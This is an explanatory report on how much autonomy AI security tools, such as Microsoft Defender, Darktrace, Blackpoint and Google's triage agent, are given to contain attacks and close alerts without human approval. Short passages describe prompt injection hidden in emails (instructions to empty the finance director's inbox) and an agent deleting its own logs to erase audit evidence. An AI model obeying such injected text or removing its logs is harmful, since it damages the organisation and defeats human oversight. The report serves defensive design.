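# What AI security tools may do without human approval, 2024–2026

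## What it means for a security tool to act on its own

Organisations use AI in defensive security work to respond to attacks and to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Responding to an attack involves reading warnings from monitoring software, working out which are real, and stopping the intruder. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now do much of both jobs. They can investigate a warning, conclude that someone has broken into a laptop and disconnect it, or find a flaw in a program and write the fix.

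A security tool acts on its own when its action takes effect before any person has agreed to it. Whether a tool is allowed to do this is a separate question from whether it is able to. The definition also doesn't depend on how sophisticated the tool is. An old antivirus program that quarantines a suspect file without asking is acting on its own, while a system that reconstructs a whole intrusion and then waits for approval is not.

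### From alert to response

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. It works mostly from logs, the records that laptops, servers, firewalls and cloud services keep of their own activity. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers the logs in one place and checks them against rules and a baseline of normal activity. When something does not fit, it raises an alert, a warning of a possible attack. In *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), official guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, the people on the security team then investigate the alert and respond as necessary.

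Suppose the alert concerns a laptop in an accounts department. Its user opened an email attachment, and seconds later the laptop started a command-line program and contacted an unfamiliar server. An analyst investigates by checking whether the server appears on lists of known attacker machines, whether other computers have contacted it, and whether the user's account has logged in from somewhere new. The investigation ends with a verdict that the alert is harmless, suspicious or malicious. If the verdict is malicious, the response usually starts with containment, which means isolating the laptop from the network, disabling the account or blocking traffic to the server.

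The verdict determines whether there is a response, which is the only step that affects the laptop. A wrong verdict of "malicious" can take a working machine offline. If an intrusion is wrongly judged harmless, the intruder stays in place, and no later step would catch the mistake unless someone reopens the alert.

Security teams are under pressure to automate because they receive so many alerts. Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day, and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. Many alerts are false, so an uninvestigated one is not necessarily a missed attack. But too many false alerts cause what the Australian Signals Directorate calls alert fatigue, in which teams miss real incidents or get to them late. Even when teams understand incidents sooner, they may not be able to act on them sooner,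 a problem the industry newsletter softwareanalyst calls the "action gap" in its *AI SOC Technoscope Series*.

### From discovery to installation

Work on vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that an attacker can exploit, is slower and involves more people. Someone discovers a possible flaw and validates it, ideally with a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers the flaw. The finder reports it privately to those who can fix it. A developer writes a patch, a code change meant to remove the flaw. In an open-source project, a maintainer then decides whether to merge the patch into the official code. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the new version.

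CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and software makers, gives a slightly different order in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, deployment. Validation follows reporting because the recipient has to check the claim too. Both orders are right because phases can recur. For example, CERT/CC notes that each recipient of a report may validate it independently. Merging is part of remediation. In the public awareness phase, the parties publish the flaw and its remedy, usually before deployment. The whole process is called coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after an agreed time.

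CERT/CC also assigns the phases to roles, which matters more for autonomy than their order. The finder discovers the flaw, the vendor prepares the patch, and only the deployer, the organisation that runs the software, installs it. A SOC that lets a tool isolate laptops owns those laptops, whereas a laboratory whose AI finds a flaw in somebody else's program owns neither the program nor the computers it runs on. However freely that AI searches for flaws, the vendor still decides whether to patch the program, and the deployer decides whether to install the patch.

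### Playbooks and agents

Automatic response is older than language models. Many SOCs run a platform for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). It carries out playbooks, which are sequences of actions that people write in advance for a particular kind of event. A playbook for a stolen password might disable the account, end its open sessions and create a ticket, in that order, every time the matching alert arrives. The Australian Signals Directorate lists system quarantine, traffic blocking and the revocation of credentials among the possible actions, and counts speed as a benefit because attackers also automate. It warns that a badly configured SOAR may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and block it, disrupting the organisation's own services. The agency therefore advises getting the SIEM's alerts right before buying a SOAR.

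An agent is an AI system that chooses its own next steps and uses tools to carry them out. *Building effective agents*, which the AI developer Anthropic published in December 2024, distinguishes agents from "workflows". In a workflow, language models and tools follow code paths that a programmer has set. In an agent, the model directs the process itself. It calls a tool, looks at the result, decides what to do next, and repeats this until the task is finished or it reaches a stopping condition. Adding a language model to a playbook, for instance to summarise each alert, does not make the playbook an agent. With the accounts laptop, a playbook would run the same three look-ups it runs for every such alert. An agent might see from the first look-up that the attachment came from a supplier's address, search for other mail from that supplier, and then examine a computer that had raised no alert.

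Whether a tool is a playbook or an agent doesn't determine who approves its actions. A playbook can isolate a machine while nobody is awake, and an agent can stop and ask before each action. But people can read a whole playbook beforehand, and by switching it on they in effect approve every action in it. They can't do this with an agent, because its steps aren't set until it runs. In the Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) description of agentic AI, people instead set goals, constraints and permissions in advance. An agent's errors can also build on one another, which is why Anthropic recommends extensive testing in sandboxes, closed environments where a mistake does no harm. A playbook has most of its limits written into it, but an agent that acts without approval needs limits that hold whatever steps it takes.

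### Five levels, and two ways of counting them

Vendors' terms don't help much in telling these arrangements apart. *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026), a talk at an AI security summit, criticizes companies for selling products as "autonomous" when they still need a human for every action. It also points out that the customer, rather than the vendor who builds the capability, grants the autonomy over time, based on evidence.

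The Security Autonomy Matrix provides a five-level scale for recording such grants. Lenny Zeltser, a security practitioner, published this planning table in August 2026 and summarised it for SANS, a security training organisation.

| Level | Name | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual | Nothing | All the work |
| L1 | Advisory | Recommends and drafts | Carries out every action |
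| L2 | Supervised | Performs the action after approval | Approves each action before it takes effect |
| L3 | Conditional | Acts within set limits | Handles exceptions and anything outside the limits |
| L4 | Independent | Acts | Audits afterwards |

At L2 the AI starts to perform actions, but a person still has to approve them. At L3 the AI also decides whether to act, and Zeltser regards this step as the biggest jump in authority. If the analyst is asleep, an L2 request leaves the network unchanged, whereas an L3 action has already happened. The limits at L3 have to be specific enough to enforce. In one of Zeltser's examples, an agent that has a high-confidence detection can cut workstations off the network without asking, but no more than five of them.

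The model for the scale is driving automation, which the engineering body SAE International grades from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, full automation. Researchers writing in 2025 had already adapted the same standard into five levels for SOCs, and at first sight the two scales match. Theirs also run from manual work through advice, action with approval and conditional autonomy to an AI that runs almost everything while people audit. They add arithmetic. Autonomy A is a number between 0 and 1:

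A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C stands for the complexity of the task, R for its risk and T for the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Trust is a weighted sum of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty. Human involvement is H = 1 − A. An A of about 0.4 to 0.6 means Level 2, 0.7 to 0.8 means Level 3, and 0.9 or more means Level 4.

Suppose a fairly simple but risky action has C = 0.4 and R = 0.8, with both weights at 0.5. The first bracket is then 0.6. With trust at 0.2, autonomy is 0.52, so a person approves the action. With trust at 0.5, autonomy is 0.70, and the system acts within limits. With trust at 0.9, it is 0.94, and people only audit. The action is equally risky in all three cases. At complete trust, the second bracket is zero and A equals 1 whatever the values of C and R, so the formula would allow a fully trusted system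 to do anything, which seems to be a flaw. Zeltser also lets a good track record raise a level, but he considers how much harm a mistake would do separately from how often mistakes happen. H has a different weakness, because it measures how much a person is involved but not when, and approval differs from audit in its timing.

The two scales also differ over the phrase "human-in-the-loop". The 2025 researchers use it in the heading of their Level 3, where analysts step in only for exceptional cases, but they also describe those analysts as "on the loop" and elsewhere tie full human-in-the-loop control to Level 1. The phrase commonly means that a person approves every action, which is L2. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended in August that people keep a human in the loop with AI agents, it meant someone to review, approve and monitor what the agents do. Australia's Digital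 Transformation Agency uses "human-on-the-loop" for systems that run autonomously while people observe and intervene when needed, which is closer to L3. In a product brochure, "human in the loop" may therefore mean a person who approves each action or one who steps in only for exceptional cases, so the level number is a safer guide.

### Why a product has no single level

A single autonomy level misleads if it describes a whole product. Amazon Web Services' *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts entire systems into four scopes by how much agency and oversight they have. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, objected that such a scheme blurs the difference between an agent that can change data but needs approval and one that can only read data but acts entirely on its own. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, called for a taxonomy of levels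 like those in other industries and asked whether one system might deserve Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others.

Zeltser assigns a separate autonomy level to each of five kinds of action: read, write, send, spend and delete. A wrong read changes nothing, though it may expose something confidential. A wrong write is recoverable once somebody notices it, though fixing it takes work. Nobody can unsend a message. An agent can spend its whole budget before anyone checks, and what it deletes may be gone for good. In his sample entry for an agent that handles incoming vulnerability reports, four of the five kinds have different levels, so a single level for the whole agent would be a meaningless average. The agent reads at L4, and it labels reports and closes exact duplicates at L3. Its replies to outside researchers wait for approval (L2), and it can only recommend the size of a reward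 (L1).

Sending and spending are easy to recognise, but telling a write from a delete takes more care. Zeltser distinguishes them by the changes that the action makes inside the system the AI is working on. If the AI could undo all of those changes in that same system with the authority it already has, the action is a write. If there is even one it could not undo, the action is a delete. Restoring from a backup does not count as undoing, because someone had to save the copy beforehand.

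Of two common containment measures, isolating a computer is a write and killing a process is a delete. Isolation only cuts the computer off the network, and the AI can reconnect it from the same product. Killing a process, which means forcing a running program to stop, erases whatever the program held in memory, and restarting the program doesn't bring that back. This is true whether the program was a stuck web server or an attacker's tool, but the two cases can still have different levels. No one needs the memory of a stuck web server, so a team might let an agent restart one freely. The memory of a suspicious program may be the only evidence of what the attacker did, which is a good reason to have a person decide.

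The result is a little counterintuitive, because isolation is often the more disruptive of the two. Cutting off the wrong server can stop a business for an hour, and reconnecting it does not recover the lost time. The test deliberately ignores such effects and looks only at the state of the system, even though a write can be a very expensive mistake.

The same classes apply to vulnerability work. Searching source code for flaws is reading, and reporting a flaw to a maintainer is sending. Merging a patch is a write if the system that merged it can also remove it. Installing an update is a write if the same tool can roll it back, but a delete if the update permanently converts a database. When an action belongs to several classes, the lowest of their levels applies. For example, an agent with writes at L3 and sends at L2 needs approval for a single command that changes a setting and notifies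 a customer.

### Where the approval gate goes

An approval gate is the point at which a person must agree before the system's action takes effect. Zeltser uses two measures to decide where to place it. Blast radius is how much damage a wrong action could do, from one user to the whole business. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action faster than its damage spreads. Turning off a firewall rule takes one click to reverse in either a test laboratory or production, but it inconveniences a few engineers in the laboratory and may affect customers in production. Reversibility depends on monitoring as much as on an undo button, because people can't reverse a fault they haven't noticed.

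Governments have adopted much the same principle. On 1 May CISA (2026), the United States' civilian cyber security agency, released guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, the agencies want human approval for actions that are high-impact or difficult to reverse, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. In particular, they want requests to delete logs quarantined until a person has reviewed them. An agent that could delete its own logs could remove the evidence needed for a later audit, which L4 depends on.

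Security agents also regularly read text written by attackers, which exposes them to prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or a web page in the hope that an AI system will follow them. For an agent that reads such material, Zeltser sets a default of L2 or lower for every class of action where mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. A team that still wants a higher level should tighten the limits on what the agent can access.

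### An agent that removes phishing mail

In an example from Zeltser, a phishing message has reached employees' mailboxes. Such an email tries to trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. An agent searches for copies and, depending on the design, either deletes them permanently or moves them to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them. Zeltser discusses the reading and the removal. The levels for the ticket and the warning are plausible ones that a team might add.

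| Action | Class | With permanent deletion | With recoverable quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mailboxes for copies | Read | L4 | L4 |
| Record findings in the SOC's ticket | Write | L3 | L3 |
| Warn the people who received it | Send | L2 | L2 |
| Remove the message | Delete | L2 | L3 |

With permanent deletion, the agent may find three hundred copies within a minute, but it must then wait for an analyst to check the list and approve the deletion. Until then, any recipient can still click the link. The team accepts the delay because the list might include a genuine invoice that resembles the fake one, and no one could recover the invoice once it was deleted. To enforce this, the team removes the agent's permission to delete permanently and has the email system hold each request until a person approves it.

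With the quarantine, a wrongly removed invoice arrives late instead of being lost, so the agent can handle routine removals alone, within limits. The team might let it remove only exact copies of a message that an analyst has already confirmed as phishing, from up to a fixed number of mailboxes, and send everything else to a person. Those limits also reduce the damage a prompt injection can do. If an email contained hidden instructions to empty the finance director's inbox, the email system would block the attempt, provided that it enforces the limits itself and does not leave them to the agent's judgement.

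Removal stays in the delete class in both columns. A quarantine does not make it a write, because a saved copy does not count under Zeltser's test. Zeltser reasons that if safeguards could change the class, a team could relabel any dangerous action by adding a recovery feature, and the label would be wrong whenever that feature failed. Quarantines do fail, through a bad setting or because the product empties them after a set number of days, so someone has to look through the removed mail before that period ends.

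Even with the quarantine in place, the agent would start at L2 and move up to L3 on its record. The SANS summary gives the removal of two legitimate messages in a quarter as an example of what would bring it back down. The L3 grant also has an end date, and if nobody renews it by then, the agent drops to L2 and a person approves each removal again. A significant change to the underlying model also reopens the decision, because the agent earned its record with the old model.

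## Automatic containment in Microsoft Defender and Darktrace

Microsoft Defender, a suite that protects an organisation's computers, accounts, email and cloud services, starts at L3, whereas the phishing agent in the last example must qualify to move there from L2. Defender's automatic attack disruption feature cuts off the computers and accounts that an intruder is using, by default without human approval. Customers of Darktrace, a British security company, choose whether its software acts alone or proposes an action and waits. Blackpoint Cyber, a smaller firm, released an agent in July 2026 that suspends accounts without asking, but only for a few patterns of attack.

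### How Defender concludes that an attack is under way

Attack disruption did not require human approval in 2024 either. *Microsoft Defender XDR automatic attack disruption* (Partyka, 2024) described it as on by default. It covered ransomware, fraud from hijacked mailboxes, and phishing that steals a login by relaying it through a fake sign-in page. The list of actions the feature may take has changed since then.

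Microsoft describes automatic containment in three stages. Defender first combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. A login from a new country may be a business trip and a burst of file changes may be a backup, but an attack is more likely when both come from one account within ten minutes. Defender then identifies which devices and accounts the attacker controls, and finally contains them.

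The models behind this include decision trees, neural networks, graph models and small language models. They can only select from a short list of responses that Microsoft has built. For device isolation, an ordinary playbook then carries out the selected response.

The threshold for acting matters most. Microsoft puts it at 99% confidence or higher, and by confidence it means the precision of a detector, the share of its detections that are real attacks:

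precision = true detections / (true detections + false detections)

Microsoft first tests a new detector in audit mode, where a detection has no consequences for the customer. It then deploys the detector gradually, and its staff keep reviewing what the detectors do.

### What it does to devices and accounts

Defender can cut off a computer in two ways. "Contain device" blocks traffic between a suspicious machine and the others. If the suspicious machine doesn't run Defender, the machines that do block traffic from its network address. "Isolate device", a newer action still in preview, works on the compromised computer itself and blocks nearly all its traffic except to the security services that analysts need. So far Microsoft allows automatic isolation only on workstations, and each isolation ends automatically after a set time.

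Defender can also restrict an account in two ways. "Disable user" suspends the account in the organisation's directory, the system that checks who may sign in, so the account stops working almost everywhere. "Contain user" makes every computer running Defender block the account, without changing the directory. According to Appel, a security practitioner, this can mean restricting sign-ins, intercepting file-sharing traffic, filtering remote commands and ending open sessions.

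Blocking at the receiving end is useful when the attacking machine doesn't run Defender. In an early case, according to Microsoft, attackers on such a machine tried to encrypt other computers remotely about half an hour after their activity began. Defender had already contained the account they were using, so the protected computers refused the connection. Later that day the attackers tried again with other accounts.

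Microsoft has published a timeline of an automatic isolation at QNET, a direct-selling company. Some time between 08:30 and 09:22, a user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker's server. That code ran at 09:23:20, and two of Defender's detection engines raised alerts within the same second. By 09:25:02 Defender had correlated the alerts and selected isolation, and at 09:25:28 the computer was off the network.

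The decision took 102 of those 128 seconds, and carrying it out took 26. No analyst acted during that time. The count starts at the first detection, so it excludes the minutes, possibly most of an hour, between the opening of the file and the first alert.

### Defaults, exclusions and reversal

An administrator who wants to approve containment beforehand could easily misread Defender's settings. Defender sorts computers into device groups, each with its own automation level. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes one level, "Semi - require approval for all folders", as requiring approval for all remediation actions, meaning clean-up such as removing a malicious file. But Microsoft's configuration guide says the Semi levels let attack disruption go ahead without manual approval. The same group can therefore have clean-up at L2 and containment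 at L3, even though the level's name mentions only approval.

An administrator who wants to keep a group out of automatic containment has to choose "No automated response", which also turns off automated investigation for that group. Administrators can also exclude individual accounts and network addresses. Microsoft advises against all these exclusions because they weaken protection. A customer who wants to opt out altogether must open a support case and briefly explain why. Defender then still raises alerts but takes no automatic action on them.

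None of these options gives the customer L2 for containment. The customer can either have L3 or receive the alert and do the rest by hand. This also reverses the principle in *Trust, Then Autonomy* that the customer grants autonomy over time, based on evidence. Microsoft grants autonomy to attack disruption in advance, and the customer may withdraw it.

Reversing these actions is simple by comparison. A yellow banner on the incident's page shows that Defender has acted, and labels mark the affected computers and accounts. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that the analyst clicks on the asset and selects "release from containment" for a device or "enable user" for an account. The Action center, a log of automatic and manual responses, has the same controls. Actions can also be reversed by accident. Microsoft warns that some organisations run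 scripts that re-enable every current employee's account, and such a script could restore an attacker's access to a disabled account during an attack.

### Acting before the attacker arrives

In November 2025 Microsoft added predictive shielding to attack disruption, which restricts computers and accounts that the attacker has not reached yet. Defender compares the attacker's activity with a map of the organisation's account permissions and known weaknesses in its machines to find which assets the attacker could reach. It uses past attacks to predict the attacker's most likely routes.

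Microsoft lists three measures that can follow. The first protects Group Policy, which administrators use to push settings to many Windows computers at once and intruders can use to push ransomware. The second stops a computer from restarting in Safe Mode, a stripped-down state that attackers use to get around security software. The third contains users whose credentials look exposed. It is less restrictive than ordinary user containment because it blocks new sessions but leaves existing ones open. Microsoft says this third measure left preview in March 2026.

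Microsoft's (2026) published example of predictive shielding comes from a large educational institution with more than two thousand devices. Microsoft reports that an attacker tried to use Group Policy to disable security controls and schedule ransomware. Defender hardened 700 devices before the ransomware was distributed and blocked about 97% of the attempted encryption. That figure comes from a single incident that Microsoft chose to publish, so it does not show how well predictive shielding works in general.

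Microsoft says that the confidence principles of attack disruption also apply here, but precision is much harder to establish for a prediction. An analyst can identify a mistaken containment by examining the laptop and finding no intruder. If Defender hardens 700 computers and no attack reaches them, however, the logs may not show whether the measure worked or was unnecessary.

Microsoft released a further extension in preview on 17 November 2026. *Vulnerability shielding* (2026) describes temporary restrictions on a computer with a known flaw, such as limits on who can connect to it, that last until the organisation installs the patch. When no attack is under way, an agent draws up a plan and simulates it against 90 days of real activity, and a person must approve the plan before it takes effect. During an attack, Defender applies the same kind of restriction on its own. The autonomy level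 therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the action, rising from L2 to L3 during an attack. Customers can roll back a restriction with one click, exempt particular devices or turn the feature off.

### Darktrace's two modes

Darktrace's software learns how each user and device normally behaves, which the company calls a "pattern of life", and responds to departures from it. Its responses are more finely graded than Defender's. The mildest blocks a device's connections to a single address, others hold the device to its usual behaviour or block all its traffic in one direction, and the most severe quarantines it completely. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the software may start with a mild response and escalate if the attacker changes tactics. If it blocks one unfamiliar server by mistake, the employee can keep working and may never notice.

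In Human Confirmation mode, the software shows what it would do and a person confirms it, which is L2. In autonomous mode, it acts at once. Darktrace lets customers limit autonomous action to certain times, devices or kinds of event, and with those limits it is L3. For example, a company might require confirmation during office hours and allow autonomous blocking at night. Darktrace's *Managing AI Decision-Making in Cyber Security* gives the usual reason, that many organisations can't staff a SOC around the clock. If a customer sets no limits and only reviews the actions later, the level is closer to L4.

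Darktrace's actions also expire. Its data sheet *Antigena Endpoint*, which uses an older name for the product, specifies that the software blocks connections or enforces the pattern of life "for a given length of time". A mistaken block therefore ends even if nobody notices it, but a real intruder also gets the connection back unless someone has dealt with the intrusion by then.

Darktrace uses an older incident to illustrate the risk of waiting for confirmation. A device downloaded a file from a server that no one at the company normally contacted. The software was in Human Confirmation mode and recommended a block. No block followed, the device contacted the server again, and the software recommended a stronger response. Darktrace argues that autonomous mode would have stopped the download immediately, which is plausible because blocking a connection is a mechanical step. But judging which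 mode is better would also require looking at cases in which a person reviewed a recommendation and rightly refused it.

These options barely changed over the period. In 2024 Darktrace already let customers choose full autonomy or limit it by time, device and event. It claimed then that many customers moved to full autonomy within weeks, and it makes the same claim now without saying how many customers did so or out of how many.

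Darktrace can isolate a device through other companies' products, including Defender. If an administrator has excluded a critical server from Defender's attack disruption, that exclusion might not stop an isolation request from Darktrace, so the administrator would have to set the limit in both products.

### Blackpoint's narrower grant

Blackpoint Cyber sells security monitoring to managed service providers, companies that run IT for many smaller businesses. Its agent covers only Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, a machine-learning filter first discards irrelevant activity, and the agent then acts when its confidence passes a threshold for particular patterns, such as suspicious logins or suspicious inbox rules. An intruder may create an inbox rule to hide replies from the mailbox's owner. The agent suspends the account,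 forces a password reset, ends open sessions and logs its reasoning. All cases below the threshold go to a human analyst with the agent's reasoning.

This is a clear example of an L3 grant, with a short list of triggers and a person to handle exceptions. Before letting the agent act, Blackpoint Cyber ran it alongside analysts until its recommendations "consistently matched" their judgement. The company doesn't give the rate of agreement or the number of incidents. It says the model keeps retraining on analysts' decisions with every incident, and presents this as a strength. But under Zeltser's rules, a significant change to the model reopens the decision about its level, and continuous retraining makes it hard to tell when the changes have become significant.

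The press release from the same day, Blackpoint Cyber (2026), calls the agent "the first generally available autonomous response capability". It may be Blackpoint's first, but Defender was containing accounts automatically years earlier. The two announcements also describe the training data differently, with one citing millions of accounts and thousands of breaches and the other nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches.

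The table sorts the actions of all three products by Zeltser's classes and by autonomy level.

| Product | Action | Class | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Contain or isolate a device | Write | L3 |
| Defender | Disable a user | Write | L3 |
| Defender | Contain a user and end open sessions | Delete | L3 |
| Defender | Contain an exposed user, blocking new sessions only | Write | L3 |
| Defender | Protect Group Policy or Safe Mode settings | Write | L3 |
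| Defender | Shield a vulnerability before an attack | Write | L2 |
| Defender | Shield a vulnerability during an attack | Write | L3 |
| Darktrace | Block or quarantine in Human Confirmation mode | Write | L2 |
| Darktrace | Block or quarantine alone, within set limits | Write | L3 |
| Darktrace | Block or quarantine alone, without set limits | Write | L4 |
| Blackpoint | Suspend an account | Write | L3 |
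| Blackpoint | Force a password reset and end sessions | Delete | L3 |

Microsoft states that a security team can undo every automatic action. The team can lift the restriction, but it can't restore a session that the software has ended, or the old password once the user has chosen a new one. The action therefore counts as a delete under Zeltser's strict test. The loss is usually trivial because the user can sign in again, though an unsaved form or a long file transfer might be gone.

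### How often containment hits the wrong target

The accuracy and speed figures for these products come from the companies that sell them, not from independent tests. Microsoft's are the most detailed. According to Microsoft's *defender news*, a collection of product announcements, attack disruption stops about 68,000 attacks a month, protects 580,000 devices from encryption, and halts ransomware in 30 seconds on average.

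If one in a hundred of those 68,000 disruptions were a mistake, there would be about 680 mistakes a month across all customers. This figure is rough because Microsoft claims 99% or higher, so the true number may be lower, and because Microsoft measures precision for each detector, while the monthly total counts attacks. Still, precision above 99% is compatible with hundreds of wrong containments a month.

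False detections are also unlikely to be spread evenly across organisations. IT staff use many of the same remote-control tools as intruders, so an organisation whose administrators work in unusual ways could have far more than its share, even with overall precision at 99%.

Microsoft itself judges whether its detections were correct, using machine-learning outputs, correlation between products and expert review. If the models and reviewers make the same mistake, Microsoft would count a wrong containment as correct. Precision also leaves out the attacks that Defender missed, so a detector that raised a single correct alert a year would have a precision of 100%.

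Blackpoint Cyber reports an average containment time of under two minutes and a fastest time of 21 seconds, but does not give an error rate or the number of incidents behind the average. SecurityInfoWatch, a trade publication, reported these times as the company's own claims.

The incidents above all involve a real attacker, so they can't show how a mistaken containment harms the people affected. Microsoft's design choices offer the best available hints. Automatic isolation applies only to workstations and expires, which Microsoft says is meant to prevent prolonged business impact. Microsoft also uses special blocking methods for critical machines to avoid lost productivity. These precautions suggest that the company expects some errors. A proper outside test would mix simulated attacks with ordinary administrative work, then report how many attacks the product missed and how many uncompromised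 machines it cut off.

### Why containment lost its gate first

A small calculation explains much of it. Let p be the probability that a detection is a real attack, C the cost of containing something harmless, and D the extra damage an attacker does while the system waits for approval. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. If the person who approves is always right, waiting has an expected cost of pD. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

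C / D < p / (1 − p)

At a precision of 99%, the right-hand side is 99, so acting is still the better choice even if a wrong containment does up to 99 times as much harm as the delay would. The limit falls to 9 at 90% precision and to 1 at 50%.

For an accountant's laptop, C might be an hour of lost work, while D could be a shared drive full of files that ransomware encrypts while an analyst reads the alert, so the inequality holds easily. For a server that runs a factory or a hospital ward, C may be thousands of times greater, and even 99% precision might not justify acting without human approval. That fits Microsoft's decision to begin automatic isolation with workstations. A time limit on each action also lowers C, and so does blocking one connection instead of the whole machine, as Darktrace can.

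The same reasoning explains the split in vulnerability shielding. When no attack is under way, an hour's delay probably does no damage, so D is close to zero and the plan can wait for approval. D rises sharply once an attacker is inside the network.

Assuming a perfect approver favours waiting for approval. A tired analyst may approve every request, in which case requiring approval adds delay and catches few errors. However, the calculation depends entirely on p, which the vendor measured for these products. An organisation could estimate its own p by first running the product in a recommend-only mode. Darktrace's Human Confirmation mode allows this, but Defender's documented settings for attack disruption include no such mode.

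*Governing Autonomous Response*, a guide from the security vendor Vijilan, recommends roughly this sequence. The system first proposes actions for people to carry out, and the team compares its decisions with what actually happened. The team then automates the narrowest and most reversible actions first, such as isolating a computer or suspending a session.

After automatic containment, Microsoft leaves investigation, clean-up and the return of machines to service to the security team, although its Security Copilot agents now do some of the investigating. At QNET, the computer was already off the network when the analysts took over, but they still had to find the root cause and decide when it was safe to reconnect the machine.

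## Alert-investigation agents from Google, CrowdStrike and Microsoft

Google, Microsoft and the American security company CrowdStrike now sell agents that do much of the investigating left to analysts after a containment like the one at QNET. All three can reach a verdict on an alert without a person. Microsoft's agent then closes the alerts it judges harmless, while the other two only report their verdicts until the customer connects those verdicts to an action.

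### One login, step by step

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed record of how a team of agents investigated one login. The user rebecca.blake had signed in to a mail server from an internal network address, and a detection rule had raised a low-severity alert.

Such an investigation begins with a hypothesis, for example that someone has stolen the user's password. If so, the logs might show failed login attempts before the successful one, or logins from outside. The agent searches for these traces and revises the hypothesis based on what it finds. Here it found seven successful logins within three minutes, all from the same address. It interpreted this as a script using the account and proposed a verdict of malicious, with a stated confidence of 0.95.

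A second agent examined the evidence without seeing the first one's reasoning. It objected that no logins had failed or come from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same pattern. A third agent weighed the two arguments and correctly ruled the alert harmless. In simpler designs, a single agent does all of this and revises its view after each search.

A person may have to step in at five points.

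| Step | What happens to the login alert | What a person may have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent picks up the alert | Start the investigation by hand |
| Search | The agent looks up other logins by the same user | Supply facts that are not in the logs, such as planned maintenance |
| Verdict | The agent calls the alert harmless and gives reasons | Check the reasoning |
| Closure | The alert leaves the queue | Approve the closure |
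| Response | None here; for a stolen password, someone disables the account | Approve the response |

Most teams can let the agent search without approval because searching only reads data. A wrong verdict does little harm as long as an analyst reads it before anything else happens. Approval therefore matters most before the agent closes an alert or responds to it.

### Closing an alert is an action too

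Closing an alert is riskier than it sounds under Zeltser's test, which counts it as a write because whoever closed the alert can reopen it. If a tool isolates the wrong laptop, the user soon calls the help desk, but a wrongly closed alert produces no error message or complaint, so nobody knows to reopen it.

The calculation for containment in the previous section has a counterpart here. Let q be the share of closed alerts that were real attacks, r the cost of having an analyst check one closure, and L the loss when an attack goes unnoticed. If the analyst's check always catches the mistake, closing without a check is cheaper when

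q < r / L

If a check costs $10 of an analyst's time and a missed intrusion costs $100,000, closing alerts without a check saves money only if fewer than one closure in 10,000 is wrong. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a team would have to recheck about 30,000 closed alerts and find no mistakes. In practice, the loss from a wrong closure is often smaller, because most intrusions set off several alerts and the team may catch the next one.

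### Google's agent and its playbooks

Google's Triage and Investigation Agent works inside Google Security Operations, the company's SIEM and SOAR platform. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent can search the customer's logs and look up files, domains and addresses in Google's threat intelligence. It also explains command lines and reconstructs the chain of programs that led to the alert.

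Once a customer has opted in, automatic investigation is on by default. The agent waits five minutes after an alert so that late log entries can arrive, then investigates for about a minute on average and 20 minutes at most. It first checks the alert's details and stops there if they suggest low risk. Otherwise it gathers context and plans further searches based on what it has found. It returns a verdict of true or false positive with a confidence level, an explanation and suggested next steps for an analyst. On its own, the agent is therefore at L1 for both closure and response.

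Customers can raise that level by placing the agent in a playbook. In an example from Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, a high-confidence false positive leads to a "Close Alert" step, and a low- or medium-confidence one goes to an analyst. A true positive leads to steps such as isolating the computer or blocking the user. In this setup, closure and response both run at L3.

The example playbook checks the agent's confidence before closing an alert but not before isolating a computer. A customer who copied it exactly would allow a low-confidence verdict to take a server offline. The missing check is easy to add because the playbook can read the agent's confidence level, but the customer has to notice that it is missing.

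Whoever can edit the playbook therefore controls the limit, and this indirect authority can be misused. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, a guide from a competing security vendor, describes a flaw, made public in August 2026, in another company's product that let people with permission to write detection rules trigger response actions they had no permission to take. A team that controls who may isolate a computer also has to control who may write the rules and playbooks that trigger isolation.

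### Nine agents announced, one in the trial

In April 2025 Google announced security agents of nine kinds, by Vectra AI's count: data management, alert triage, investigation, response, threat research, threat hunting, malware analysis, exposure management and detection engineering. Google Cloud expected to preview the triage agent for selected customers in the second quarter of that year.

The trial documentation of August 2026 offers only the Triage and Investigation Agent, as Vectra AI reports. It sets the terms for that agent's free trial and does not list everything Google had released. In June 2026 Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* also presented a threat hunting agent and a "Labs" area for experimental agents. The name "Triage and Investigation Agent" suggests that two of the nine kinds, triage and investigation, became a single product.

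TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reported in June 2026 that the agent was generally available and had investigated more than five million alerts. According to Google's manual in October 2026, the agent still ended each investigation with suggestions for an analyst, which Google said might later include advice on remediation. Acting on the suggestions was still left to the customer's playbooks.

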